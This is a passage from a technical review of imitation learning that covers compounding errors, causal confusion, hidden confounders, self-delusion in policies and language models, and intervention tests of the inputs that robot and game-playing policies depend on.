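Spencer and colleagues also give bounds on the extra cost of the cloned policy's mistakes. Let T be the number of steps in a run, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's average rate of disagreement with the expert on the states in the demonstrations. Until its first mistake, the policy stays in states that the expert visits, so the chance of any mistake during the run is at most Tε. A mistake can add at most 1 to the cost of each of at most T steps, so the expected extra cost is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

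If the expert labels the states that the learner itself reaches, as in the DAgger algorithm, the policy can learn to recover and the bound becomes uTε. Here ε is the error on those states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the loss counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1. For a run of 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001, a bound of Tε allows one bad step, while T²ε allows all 1,000 and so guarantees nothing.

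Which bound applies depends on two conditions, and Spencer and colleagues use them to define three regimes.

| Regime | Can the model represent the expert's rule? | Does the expert visit every state the learner may reach? | Extra cost of plain cloning | How to reach a bound proportional to Tε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | falls to zero as ε does | cloning with enough data already does better |
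| Goldilocks | no | yes | at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller | demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | no | no | up to T²ε | repeated questions to the expert |

The constant C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. In the car example, suppose the images show every hazard but the network misjudges 5% of them, so that it never brakes once the light is off. It then spends 20% of steps with a hazard present and the light off, compared with 1.6% for the expert, so C = 12.5. The network disagrees with the expert on 2.6% of the demonstrations. With u = 1, the Goldilocks bound on the error rate is 12.5 × 2.6% = 32.5% of steps, and the actual rate is 20%. The other bound, T²ε, exceeds T once T reaches 39 steps.

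Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE for the Goldilocks regime. The simplest version runs the current policy in a simulator to see which states it reaches. It then retrains the policy on the old demonstrations, with each frame weighted by how much more often the policy visits that state than the expert does. The retrained policy reaches new states, so the procedure repeats.

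In the car example, frames with a hazard and no light get a weight of 12.5, while frames with a clear road and no light get about 1.02. When the network detects a hazard and the light is off, the expert brakes in 27.9% of those frames before weighting and 82.6% after, so the retrained policy brakes. This assumes that the weights come from something more reliable than the policy's own detector. ALICE's guarantee therefore includes a term for errors in the estimated ratios.

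There is less experimental support. On common control benchmarks, with 25 demonstrations per task, plain cloning did nearly as well as the expert, so there was little left for ALICE to improve. Cloned policies scored 3,258 on Hopper, against the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, against the expert's 4,487. Spencer and colleagues also repeated published experiments in which cloning had done badly, including de Haan and colleagues', and report that stronger optimisation and different models gave reasonable results. But their table of scores has no separate entry for policies that received the previous action, which is where de Haan and colleagues saw the failure. Spencer and colleagues consider these benchmarks too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers meet on real cars.

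### What the statistical account leaves out

Without full support, even unlimited data doesn't determine what a policy will do in states the expert never enters. This matters because, in practice, the policy's error on the expert's states is small but positive. With zero error, it would never leave those states. A skilled expert in a predictable task produces nearly the same run every time, so after one slip the policy may reach a state where its training didn't constrain its choice. More runs by the same expert would cover nearly the same states.

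de Haan and colleagues' version of the brake light, in which the indicator comes on immediately, can be harder still. If the camera captures each frame just after the driver presses the pedal, the light and the braking agree in every frame, and no quantity of such recordings favours the hazard over the light. Spencer and colleagues' argument doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the state comes before the action.

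A causal graph can also identify in advance which inputs will mislead a policy. Saying that the policy relied on inputs subject to strong covariate shift, meaning a change in how often each input occurs, describes the failure once it has happened. ALICE needs a simulator to detect the shift. The car's causal graph is enough to predict that a change of driver will affect what the light indicates but not what the camera reading indicates. Even where more data would cure the error, the graph shows which frames to collect, those in which the light does not match the hazard.

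*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* comes close to a direct reply. It acknowledges that work on causal confusion implicitly assumes no hidden variables, but still models the spurious correlation as a hidden confounder of earlier states and present actions. It treats Spencer and colleagues' setting as a special case. This puts several problems into one framework, but it doesn't show that the 2019 experiments contained a hidden confounder, which was the point in dispute.

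Spencer and colleagues do make one large concession to de Haan and colleagues, agreeing that the policy will perform badly even with unlimited data if the expert acts on something missing from the recordings.

### When a cause is hidden

A small example in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, by Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, shows how bad the error can be. A driver decides whether to accelerate (X) using the speeds and positions of the cars (Z) and the tail light of the car in front (L). A drone overhead records X and Z but can't see L. All three variables are 0 or 1, the four combinations of Z and L are equally likely, and the reward depends on whether the action suits the combination.

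| Z | L | Expert's action X | Reward if X = 0 | Reward if X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The expert earns a reward of 1 every time. For either value of Z, the expert accelerates in half the cases, so a perfect clone that receives only Z accelerates at random half the time and earns an average reward of 0.5. No other policy based on Z alone does better, because Z carries no information about which action is right.

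Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim ask when this can happen in general. The learner doesn't observe the reward Y, so it can't compare policies by reward and can only try to match the expert. The paper calls the expert's performance imitable if the recordings determine a policy π with P(y | do(π)) = P(y) in every model that has the given causal graph.

Their first theorem covers the simplest case, in which the policy's inputs include all the parents of the action and no further hidden variable influences both the action and something else in the graph. The expert's performance is then imitable, and the imitating policy is P(x | parents of X), which is what behavioural cloning learns. Spencer and colleagues cite this theorem to support their own argument.

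If some of the parents are missing, the test is the π-backdoor criterion. Delete the arrows out of the action X, then look for a set Z among the policy's permitted inputs that d-separates X from the reward. With the outgoing arrows gone, any remaining connection between the two consists of reasons for the expert's action that also bear on the reward in some other way. The second theorem says that the expert's performance is imitable if and only if such a set exists, and that the policy P(x | z) then achieves it. The "if" half takes one line:

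P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) π(x | z) P(z) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(x | z) P(z) = P(y)

The sums run over x and z. The middle step replaces do(x) with x and π with the expert's frequencies. The second rule of do-calculus allows the first replacement because Z blocks the backdoor paths.

On the highway, the path X ← L → Y stays open because the drone doesn't record the tail light, L, so no set meets the criterion. If the tail light influenced the driver but had no other effect on the reward, Z would be enough. A hidden cause of the expert's action doesn't harm imitation if it affects the outcome only through that action.

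The criterion also shows that an extra input can harm a policy even without feedback. In a modified version of the highway task, the recordings include the braking of a car on the left. Both the hidden tail light and the weather affect that braking, and the weather also affects the reward. The left car's braking is therefore a collider, and a policy that conditions on it opens a path between the expert's action and the reward. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim measured the gap between each policy's distribution of rewards and the expert's by summing the absolute differences in probability. The gap was 0.0018 without the left car as an input and 0.2937 with it.

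When the criterion fails, the graph alone can't guarantee that an imitator can match the expert, but the recorded probabilities may still make a match possible. In one of the paper's examples, where the reward is recorded, the expert chooses action 0 in 82% of cases and earns an average reward of 0.82. Copying those frequencies earns only about 0.70, because the clone's choices no longer line up with the hidden variable. Always choosing 0 earns 0.82, the same as the expert. The imitator can work this out from the data because the action affects the reward only through an intermediate variable that is also recorded. When the reward is not recorded, the paper's algorithm looks for a surrogate, a set of recorded variables through which all of the action's influence on the reward must pass.

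### The noisy camera again

Suppose the car's reward is 1 for braking at a hazard or not braking on a clear road, and 0 otherwise. The hazard causes the expert's braking and also affects the reward, and neither the camera reading nor the light blocks that path. The expert's performance is not imitable if the camera errs at 5% of steps. With a perfect camera, the hazard is in effect an input, and the first theorem applies.

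The criterion requires an exact match in every model with the same graph, so the result is the same whether the camera is wrong at 5% of steps or once in a million. It doesn't measure how far a policy falls short of that match. With the 5% camera, a policy that uses only the present reading is right at 95% of steps, which might or might not be good enough.

More demonstrations don't fix the policy that uses both the camera and the light. Even a billion frames would only give a more precise estimate of how often the expert brakes when the camera reports a hazard and the light is off, which is 27.9% of the time. But when the policy itself drives and never brakes, a hazard is present in 82.6% of the steps with those same two inputs.

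Spencer and colleagues describe the effect of a hidden confounder as covariate shift too, but strictly, covariate shift changes only how often each input occurs, not the right action for it. Here the right action changes. ALICE's weights can't correct this if they depend only on the recorded inputs. The policy meets this pair of inputs about four times as often as the expert does, so every frame with the pair would get a weight of about four, whether or not the expert braked, and the share with braking would stay at 27.9%. The calculation that worked for the unreliable network depended on knowing which frames contained a hazard. In this example, someone could infer that from the expert's braking, but only if they already knew that the expert brakes exactly when there is a hazard.

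A hidden cause can do more damage if its frequency also changes between training and use. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that can see the hidden variable once deployed but train on demonstrations that omit it. Suppose a waiter serves tea to locals and coffee to other guests, and the records show that 70% of the drinks were tea but not who got them. If the learner knows that 70% of those guests were locals, it can work out that locals drink tea. If it doesn't know the share of locals, the records fit the opposite rule equally well, and a learner that guesses wrong serves everyone the wrong drink.

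Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the hidden variable affects the reward but not how the situation develops, and has at least as many values as there are actions. If the variable affects how the situation develops but not the reward, any fixed rule that reproduces the recorded frequencies of states and actions is optimal, as long as the demonstrations include every value of the variable that can occur in use.

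### Instruments for hidden noise

Some hidden influences are unknown even to the expert. Econometricians deal with such noise by using an instrument, a recorded variable that affects the input of interest, is independent of the hidden noise, and affects the outcome only through that input. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a naive learner may conclude that high prices attract customers. Fuel costs change the price without changing how many people want to fly, so the change in sales that follows a change in fuel costs shows the effect of price.

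*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* uses the early part of a run as the instrument. If the noise in the expert's actions is additive and has no connection with the noise k steps earlier, the history up to that point, hₜ₋ₖ, is independent of the present noise. The method looks for a policy π whose errors average to zero given that older history:

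E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

In simulations with both kinds of hidden variable, ordinary cloning earned little more reward than a random policy, and this method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as k grew, because older history predicts the present less well. According to the paper, data generally can't verify k, and additive noise is often an unrealistic assumption in healthcare.

### A policy's own actions as evidence

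A hidden cause creates a further problem for policies that remember what they have done. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The recorded experts know where it is and always open the right box. A model trained on their choices and the results, but not on what they knew, correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize.

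Now the model chooses. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty. The correct prediction is 1/2. With θ for the location of the prize and a for the choice of box,

- P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1
- P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

An expert's choice is evidence about the prize's location because the location caused the choice. When the model chooses, no arrow runs from the location to the choice, so the choice doesn't change the probabilities for the location. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for the mistake of treating the model's own choice as evidence. Avoiding it requires knowing the causal structure, because if a host waited for the choice and then put the prize in the chosen box, the choice would determine where the prize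 was.

A wrong prediction about one box does no harm because the choice is already made, but over several rounds a wrong prediction does do harm. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The recorded expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a model that doesn't know the best arm pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the two ways of updating on this give opposite results.

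| | Weight for "arm 3 is best" | Weight for each other arm | Probability that arm 3 is best (20% before the pull) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pull treated as an expert's pull | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 33% |
| Own pull treated as an intervention | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8% |

In the first row, each losing pull doubles the odds in favour of the arm that lost, because the model treats its own pull as stronger evidence than the result. Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs for each method, in which arm 1 was the best. The models that treated their pulls as evidence settled on arms 3, 1 and 2, while all three that treated them as interventions ended up pulling mainly arm 1.

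The dashboard light leads to the same mistake because it records the policy's own last action. If we treat that action as an intervention, the light no longer enters the calculation, the probability of a hazard given a hazard report is 82.6%, and the policy brakes. The policy is then the same as the camera-only policy, which is right at 95% of steps.

### Training signals for observations and actions

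A network can learn to make this distinction if it receives different training signals for what it observes and what it does. For observations, it predicts the next one and pays a penalty based on what actually happens, which Ortega and colleagues call factual teaching. For actions, it predicts what the expert would do, draws its own action from that prediction and carries it out. An expert who knows the hidden variable then says what they would have done at that point, and the penalty depends on the probability the network had given to the expert's action. This is counterfactual teaching. After enough training, the network approximates

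P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

in which its own past actions enter as interventions and the observations o enter as ordinary evidence.

The procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger addresses distribution shift, and Ortega and colleagues note that its advantage over cloning disappears if the learner can predict the expert exactly. When the expert acts on a hidden variable, the bias remains no matter how much capacity or data the model has.

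Stored demonstrations can't supply the counterfactual signal. Suppose the expert opened box 2 in a recorded run, and the learner chooses box 1. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. It would be wrong to continue with a recording in which an expert opened box 1, because the prize was in box 1 in that run. A dataset that contained every possible sequence of events would have the same defect. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from stored demonstrations as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the hidden variables might be.

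They also list conditions under which self-delusion does little harm. For example, if the observations soon reveal the hidden variable, it hardly matters what the model infers from its own actions.

### The padlock experiment

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect with a game. A padlock has 15 switches that start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn until all of them match a secret code. Ten positions in the code are fixed, and the other five change from game to game. The experts in the training data know the whole code and never need more than 15 moves. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the ten fixed positions but has no way to determine the other five.

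In the training data, an expert who has finished flipping switches has always opened the lock. The researchers measured how far the model's predicted probability of an open lock, after its own moves, was from the true probability. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. They then trained the model further on games it had played, labelled as failures when the code was wrong.

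| | Divergence from the true probability | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

The model's false confidence fell almost eightfold, but it solved hardly any more games. Further training taught it that its own moves are not evidence that a lock is open, but gave it no information about the five hidden positions. The last row shows that the expert games were still useful.

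Douglas and colleagues say that Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim had already described the same problem, while Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion unrelated to observational confounding. Both problems involve a hidden cause of the expert's action, but the consequences differ. In the tail-light example, no way of treating past actions would help, because the policy never gets any information about the light. In the slot machine example, the payouts gradually reveal the best arm, and the model goes wrong only because it also treats its own pulls as evidence.

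The hidden variable can also be who is playing. In a second game from Douglas and colleagues, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time regardless of what follows, and any other sequence loses. When players choose at random, an opening diamond wins only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of winning games open with a heart. A model that imitates the winners therefore opens with a heart two thirds of the time. But after an opening diamond, it would play two more diamonds and win every time. Its choice of opening reflects the poor play that usually followed a diamond in the data, and more games by the same random players would not change that.

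Training the model on its own winning games corrects the error. With each round, the share of its games that open with a diamond rises, from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. For a finite game with a reward at the end, Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this step converges to an optimal policy, provided the original players sometimes tried every action in every state. They also tested the method on noughts and crosses, using a model trained on every possible game. Asked to win as first player against a random opponent, the model scored 0.71 at first and 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

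### Language models

A language model writes one token at a time, using what it has already written as input, so it could make this mistake too. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the text it learned from, people who named an author usually knew the name, so the guess raises the probability of further statements that assume Maxwell wrote the paper. Douglas and colleagues expect later training on a model's own outputs, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to weaken the effect. Their experiments used only small models and simple games.

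Evidence from large models is indirect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines self-conditioning, in which a model's own earlier outputs lead it into further errors. Based on a manual review of failed runs, the paper estimates that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for AI assistants), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop). In one run, an early memory note omitted which objects the agent had already visited, and all the later notes omitted them too. The paper cautions that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on these tasks. Such failures also need not be self-delusion in Ortega and colleagues' sense, since an incomplete note would mislead a reader no matter who wrote it.

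*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. The experimenters interrupted a model's reasoning about a grid task and inserted one sentence, which claimed that a second look at the grid showed the model's second-choice action to be correct. The analysis covers 201 cases in which the model had chosen a different action without the interruption. The inserted sentence changed the model's preferred action every time when the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. Tests with control sentences indicated that the inserted sentence's content, and not merely the extra text, caused the changes.

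The inserted sentence described no feature of the grid, so the model changed its choice because of an assertion that looked like part of its own reasoning. Self-delusion would produce this result, but so could ordinary trust in a written statement. A model's reasoning stores the results of earlier steps, and the model could not work through a problem if it ignored them. The experimenters also wrote the sentence themselves, rather than using one the model had generated. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a model's response to a claim it had generated with its response to the same claim from someone else.

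## Testing which inputs a trained policy depends on

Inserting a sentence into a language model's reasoning is an experiment on the model's input. The same kind of experiment works on any trained policy, because anyone who has the policy can give it any input and record its action.

### Two causal questions

When people ask whether a policy has learned the right causes, they often confuse what caused the expert's action with what causes the policy's action. In the car example, the hazard makes the expert brake, but the light alone makes the light-only policy brake. The causes can differ even for a policy that drives fairly well, since the camera-only policy acts on a reading that never made the expert brake.

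Recordings can leave out a cause of the expert's action, but a trained policy has no hidden causes of this kind. Its designers know every input, and nothing else affects the action except random numbers that the program draws independently. If we set the inputs to x ourselves, then

P(a | do(x)) = π(a | x)

so running the network on an edited input gives the interventional probabilities directly. (If the policy has a memory, x must include what the memory holds.)

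Held-out error does not show which inputs the expert acted on or which inputs the policy depends on. Experts who act for different reasons can produce the same recordings, and policies that depend on different inputs can fit those recordings equally well.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how little we can learn from the scores of vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take images and a written instruction. They trained one version of a model normally and another with the instructions masked. On two large collections of robot recordings, the training loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without. They call these losses comparable, although the second is about 60% higher. Their rollouts provide better evidence. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks that resembled the training data, the version without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the normal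 one in 47.8%. In simulated scenes that looked different from the training data, the version without instructions almost never succeeded, while a normally trained model of the same design succeeded in 55.2% of trials.

A model that never received instructions can still score well on familiar scenes, so a good score there isn't evidence that a model uses its instructions. Comparing that model with a normally trained one doesn't show that the normally trained model ignored its instructions, either. To find that out, we have to change the instructions it receives and see whether its behavior changes.

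### Changing one input at a time

The basic test has four steps:

1. Choose a variable that the policy might depend on.
2. Change it in recorded observations and leave the other inputs as they were.
3. Compare the policy's action probabilities before and after the change.
4. Run the policy with the change in place and see whether it behaves differently.

For the dashboard light, step 3 measures π(brake | c, light on) − π(brake | c, light off) for each camera reading c. The table shows the test results for the three policies that always take the more likely action. The first two rows use frames from the expert's drives.

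| Test | Camera only | Light only | Camera and light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the light: share of frames in which the action changes | 0% | 100% | 23% |
| Flip the camera reading: share of frames in which the action changes | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Remove the bulb: steps right in a rollout | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Wire the bulb to a battery: steps right in a rollout | 95% | 20% | 95% |

Flipping the inputs is enough to tell the three policies apart. The policy with both inputs brakes only when the camera reports a hazard and the light is on. Flipping the light therefore changes its decision in the 23% of frames with a hazard report, and flipping the camera input changes it in the 20% of frames with the light on.

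The choice of frames affects the result. In that policy's own rollouts, the light stays off, so flipping the camera reading never changes the action. Someone who tested only those frames would conclude that the policy ignores the camera.

The rollouts show whether the dependence does harm, but testing only one kind of change may not be enough. With the bulb wired to a battery, the policy with both inputs behaves exactly like the camera-only policy. If that were the only test, a policy that never brakes in a normal car once the light is off would pass.

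Comparing probabilities reveals more than comparing chosen actions. When the camera shows a clear road, switching on the light raises the probability of braking from 0.1% to 37.7% for the policy with both inputs, but not braking remains more likely.

### Removing or contradicting the instruction

The instruction is the easiest input to set in a vision-language-action model because it is a line of text. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the successor to π0, are the same general kind of model as π0.

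The researchers first deleted the instruction. Then they kept LIBERO's scene layouts but wrote 50 new tasks for them, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. They ran each new task 50 times and counted how often the robot completed it and how often the robot instead completed the task it had been trained on in that scene.

| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: new task completed | New instruction: familiar task completed |
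|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A robot could score low on a new task simply because it lacked the skill. The last column rules that out as the whole explanation, because a robot that merely lacked the skill would not complete a different task so often.

Success without an instruction differed greatly between scenes, which the averages don't show. In one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, several tasks share the same scene, and the three models' success without an instruction fell to between 3% and 10%. Lian and colleagues' model trained without instructions also did badly on that group, with 9.8%, but it scored 86% or more on the other three, where the instruction is redundant because the image already identifies the task.

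Deleting the instruction may also understate how much a model relies on the image. On the tasks that involve different objects, π0 completed the familiar task in 26.8% of trials without an instruction, but in 45.0% of trials on the corresponding new tasks, where the instruction asked for something else. For long tasks, the figures were 15.6% and 63.1%, respectively. These models had not been trained on empty instructions, so an empty one may disrupt the robot's movements as well as its choice of task.

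Fang and colleagues also removed the familiar object from the scene in 15 of the new tasks. With the instructions unchanged, average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%, so some of the earlier failures were not due to a lack of skill. But removing an object also leaves the arm fewer things to touch and may clear its path, so the gain could have more than one cause.

In a real-robot experiment, π0.5 was trained with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The robot went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to pick up the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to pick up the right one. It successfully grasped the middle cup in all 15 of those trials. With three soft-drink cans of the same shape and a similar imbalance in the demonstrations, the robot went for the wrong can in only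 1 of 20 trials when the target was a can with fewer demonstrations. The same model can therefore follow an instruction that specifies a brand but fail to follow one that specifies a position.

### Words that trigger movements

A policy can also respond to every instruction and still misuse the words. In a simulated coffee-making task from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the robot must choose between two objects, one above the other. Some instructions identify the object by position and others by colour. In training, each kind of instruction appeared with a particular layout, and the test swapped the layouts. The objects, positions and movements were familiar from training. Choosing at random would be right half the time.

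| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6's 5% on colour instructions is so far below chance that the colour words must have affected its movements. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the paper concludes that the word triggered that movement wherever the red object was. The same rule explains the 100% on position instructions, because "top" calls for an upward movement in either layout. A policy that turns words directly into movements would get all of these instructions right, so the perfect score is not evidence that the model matched the words to the image.

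The comparison between models is less certain. The researchers froze GR00T-N1.6's vision and language layers during fine-tuning to preserve what it had already learned, which may have contributed to its result. The percentages are all multiples of five, which would fit 20 trials per instruction. With that many trials, none of π0.5's four scores would differ reliably from chance.

Another test from the same paper uses a cue that, like the dashboard light, normally results from the robot's own previous action. In the training episodes, the robot starts with two burgers on the table, packs one, leaving one on the table, and then packs the fries. When the researchers started an episode with only one burger, the models skipped it and went for the fries. On a real robot told to put all the fruit in a basket, π0.5 packed a lemon and then grasped at empty air where a second fruit had been in training.

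### Cues set against the instruction

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, built misleading cues into the training data. Each experiment has two tasks, and in training each task always appears with its own visual cue, such as a camera angle. The test swaps the cues. The researchers count separately how often the robot carries out the instruction and how often it attempts the task paired with that cue in training.

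The table shows some of their results for ordinary training. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model, and SmolVLA-V1 is a variant built on an earlier version of its vision-language model. On the real robot, the cup's colour predicted whether the cup belonged on the left or right. In the last two rows, a blue towel in the background also predicted this.

| Cue | Model | Success with training pairings | Success with cues swapped | Followed the cue when swapped |
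|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle (simulation) | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Camera angle (simulation) | π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| Camera angle (simulation) | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Cup colour (real robot) | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour (real robot) | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and towel (real robot) | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Cup colour and towel (real robot) | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

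In the last two rows, both models succeeded every time with the training pairings, but when the cue was swapped, one followed it in about a quarter of trials and the other in all of them. Both models were trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone don't determine whether a model takes a shortcut. It helps to count both how often a model follows the cue and how often it completes the instructed task. In the simulation, SmolVLA never followed the camera angle, but it rarely completed the instructed task either.

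Rollouts like these take time, so Gerigk and colleagues propose a measure called the action margin, which needs only recorded images. It uses the network's features, the numbers in its last layer from which it produces the action. For each training pairing, they average the features over the first frames of the demonstrations. They then combine the instruction from one pairing with an image from the other and compute

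m = (distance to the average with the same instruction − distance to the average with the same cue) / distance between the two averages

The margin m lies between −1 and 1. For example, if the features fall on the line between the two averages, three quarters of the way towards the average with the same cue, then m = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A positive margin suggests that the policy will follow the cue, and a negative margin suggests that it will follow the instruction.

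The action margin and the rollouts ranked the 21 cases (seven models, each at three sizes of camera-angle difference) similarly, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. All 21 cases come from the same pair of tasks. The action margin also uses only the first frame, so it can't detect a shortcut that appears halfway through a task.

The researchers also blocked the connections from the image to the action, one layer at a time, and recomputed the margin. The image shifted the features towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted them back in later layers, but this correction was weak or absent in models prone to shortcuts.

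A network can also contain information that doesn't control its actions. With a training method designed to reduce shortcuts, π0 went from following the camera angle in 99% of swapped trials to following it in none. Simple classifiers could still identify the task from the image features of models trained this way. Such classifiers, like those in the studies of observation histories, show what information is available to the policy. Testing whether an action depends on that information requires changing an input or a feature.

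Even a measure based on changes can mislead if it tracks only the model's features and not its actions. Gerigk and colleagues compare how much the features change when they swap the instruction and when they swap the image. A penalty on attention to the image raised the instruction's share of this change above 90% in every model they tried, but π0 still followed the wrong cue in 68% of swapped trials.

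### Agents that learned by acting

Reinforcement-learning agents learn from the results of their own actions during training instead of copying an expert. An agent that relied on the dashboard light and never braked would lose reward at every hazard. But this corrects an agent's reliance on a correlation only if the agent's own actions break that correlation.

In Pong, the agent controls one paddle and usually plays against a simple program that moves the other. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) noticed that this program follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are over 99% correlated. When they made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, agents that had played well dropped to the level of random play.

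An image without an opponent is unlike anything in training, so its unfamiliarity could have caused some of the drop. More direct evidence comes from another kind of agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained, whose decisions they could read as a tree of simple rules. In the game state they examined, the agent chose its move by comparing the heights of the two paddles. When they removed the opponent from its inputs and retrained it, it could play with or without a visible opponent, so the ball was enough to guide its play.

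They describe the problem as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested it. Its agents struggled against an opponent that tracked the ball only when it was approaching and moved at random otherwise. The paper infers that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use its paddle as an extra sign of where the ball is, and describes them as unsuitable for playing against people. It bases this inference on how well agents trained and does not directly test what they depended on.

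The opponent's paddle is a stable proxy for the ball as long as the opponent stays the same. The relation holds through millions of frames of training because nothing the agent does with its own paddle breaks it, but it fails when a person controls the opponent's paddle.

Pong also shows why the two causal questions need separate answers. De Haan and colleagues cloned an expert that was itself a reinforcement-learning agent. If the expert followed the opponent's paddle, the paddle was a real cause of its actions, and a clone that did the same would have identified that cause correctly while also copying the expert's weakness.

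### Saliency maps

Many researchers use saliency maps to look for the inputs an agent depends on. These maps colour each part of an image according to how strongly it affects the network's output. Researchers can make one by intervening on the pixels. They blur a small region, record how much the output changes, and repeat this across the image.

Saliency maps for Pong differ between studies. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), an agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time showed little saliency except on its own paddle as the ball approached. The paper concludes that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent. Delfosse and colleagues' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play. But those agents' performance collapsed when the opponent disappeared, so a map can show that an object matters without showing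 how the agent uses it.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps in 11 papers. In 40 of them, the researchers explained the agent's behaviour rather than only describing where it was looking. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

To test explanations based on saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues used versions of two Atari games in which they could change the game's state and have the game redraw the image. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a popular explanation holds that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The maps highlight the tunnel, but when the researchers moved it sideways, the highlighting became stronger or weaker depending on the tunnel's position. This casts doubt on whether the agent recognises tunnels in general.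 It is weaker evidence about aiming, because they measured the map and not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers fixed the score at one value, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent's rewards changed, often because it died early, so it did depend on the score. One explanation they consider is that the game always unfolds in the same way, so the agent can use the score to work out which move comes next. But the maps looked much the same however the score was changed, and changes in saliency correlated at most weakly (0.27) with changes in reward. The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but not which changes to the score would affect its rewards.

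### What the tests can miss

Blurring part of an image or deleting an instruction may produce an input unlike anything in training, so the network's response may reveal little about how it normally behaves. Atrey and colleagues therefore prefer to change the game's state and render a new image from it. The equivalent for a robot is moving the real cup instead of editing it out of the picture. For the same reason, replacing one familiar instruction with another is safer than deleting it.

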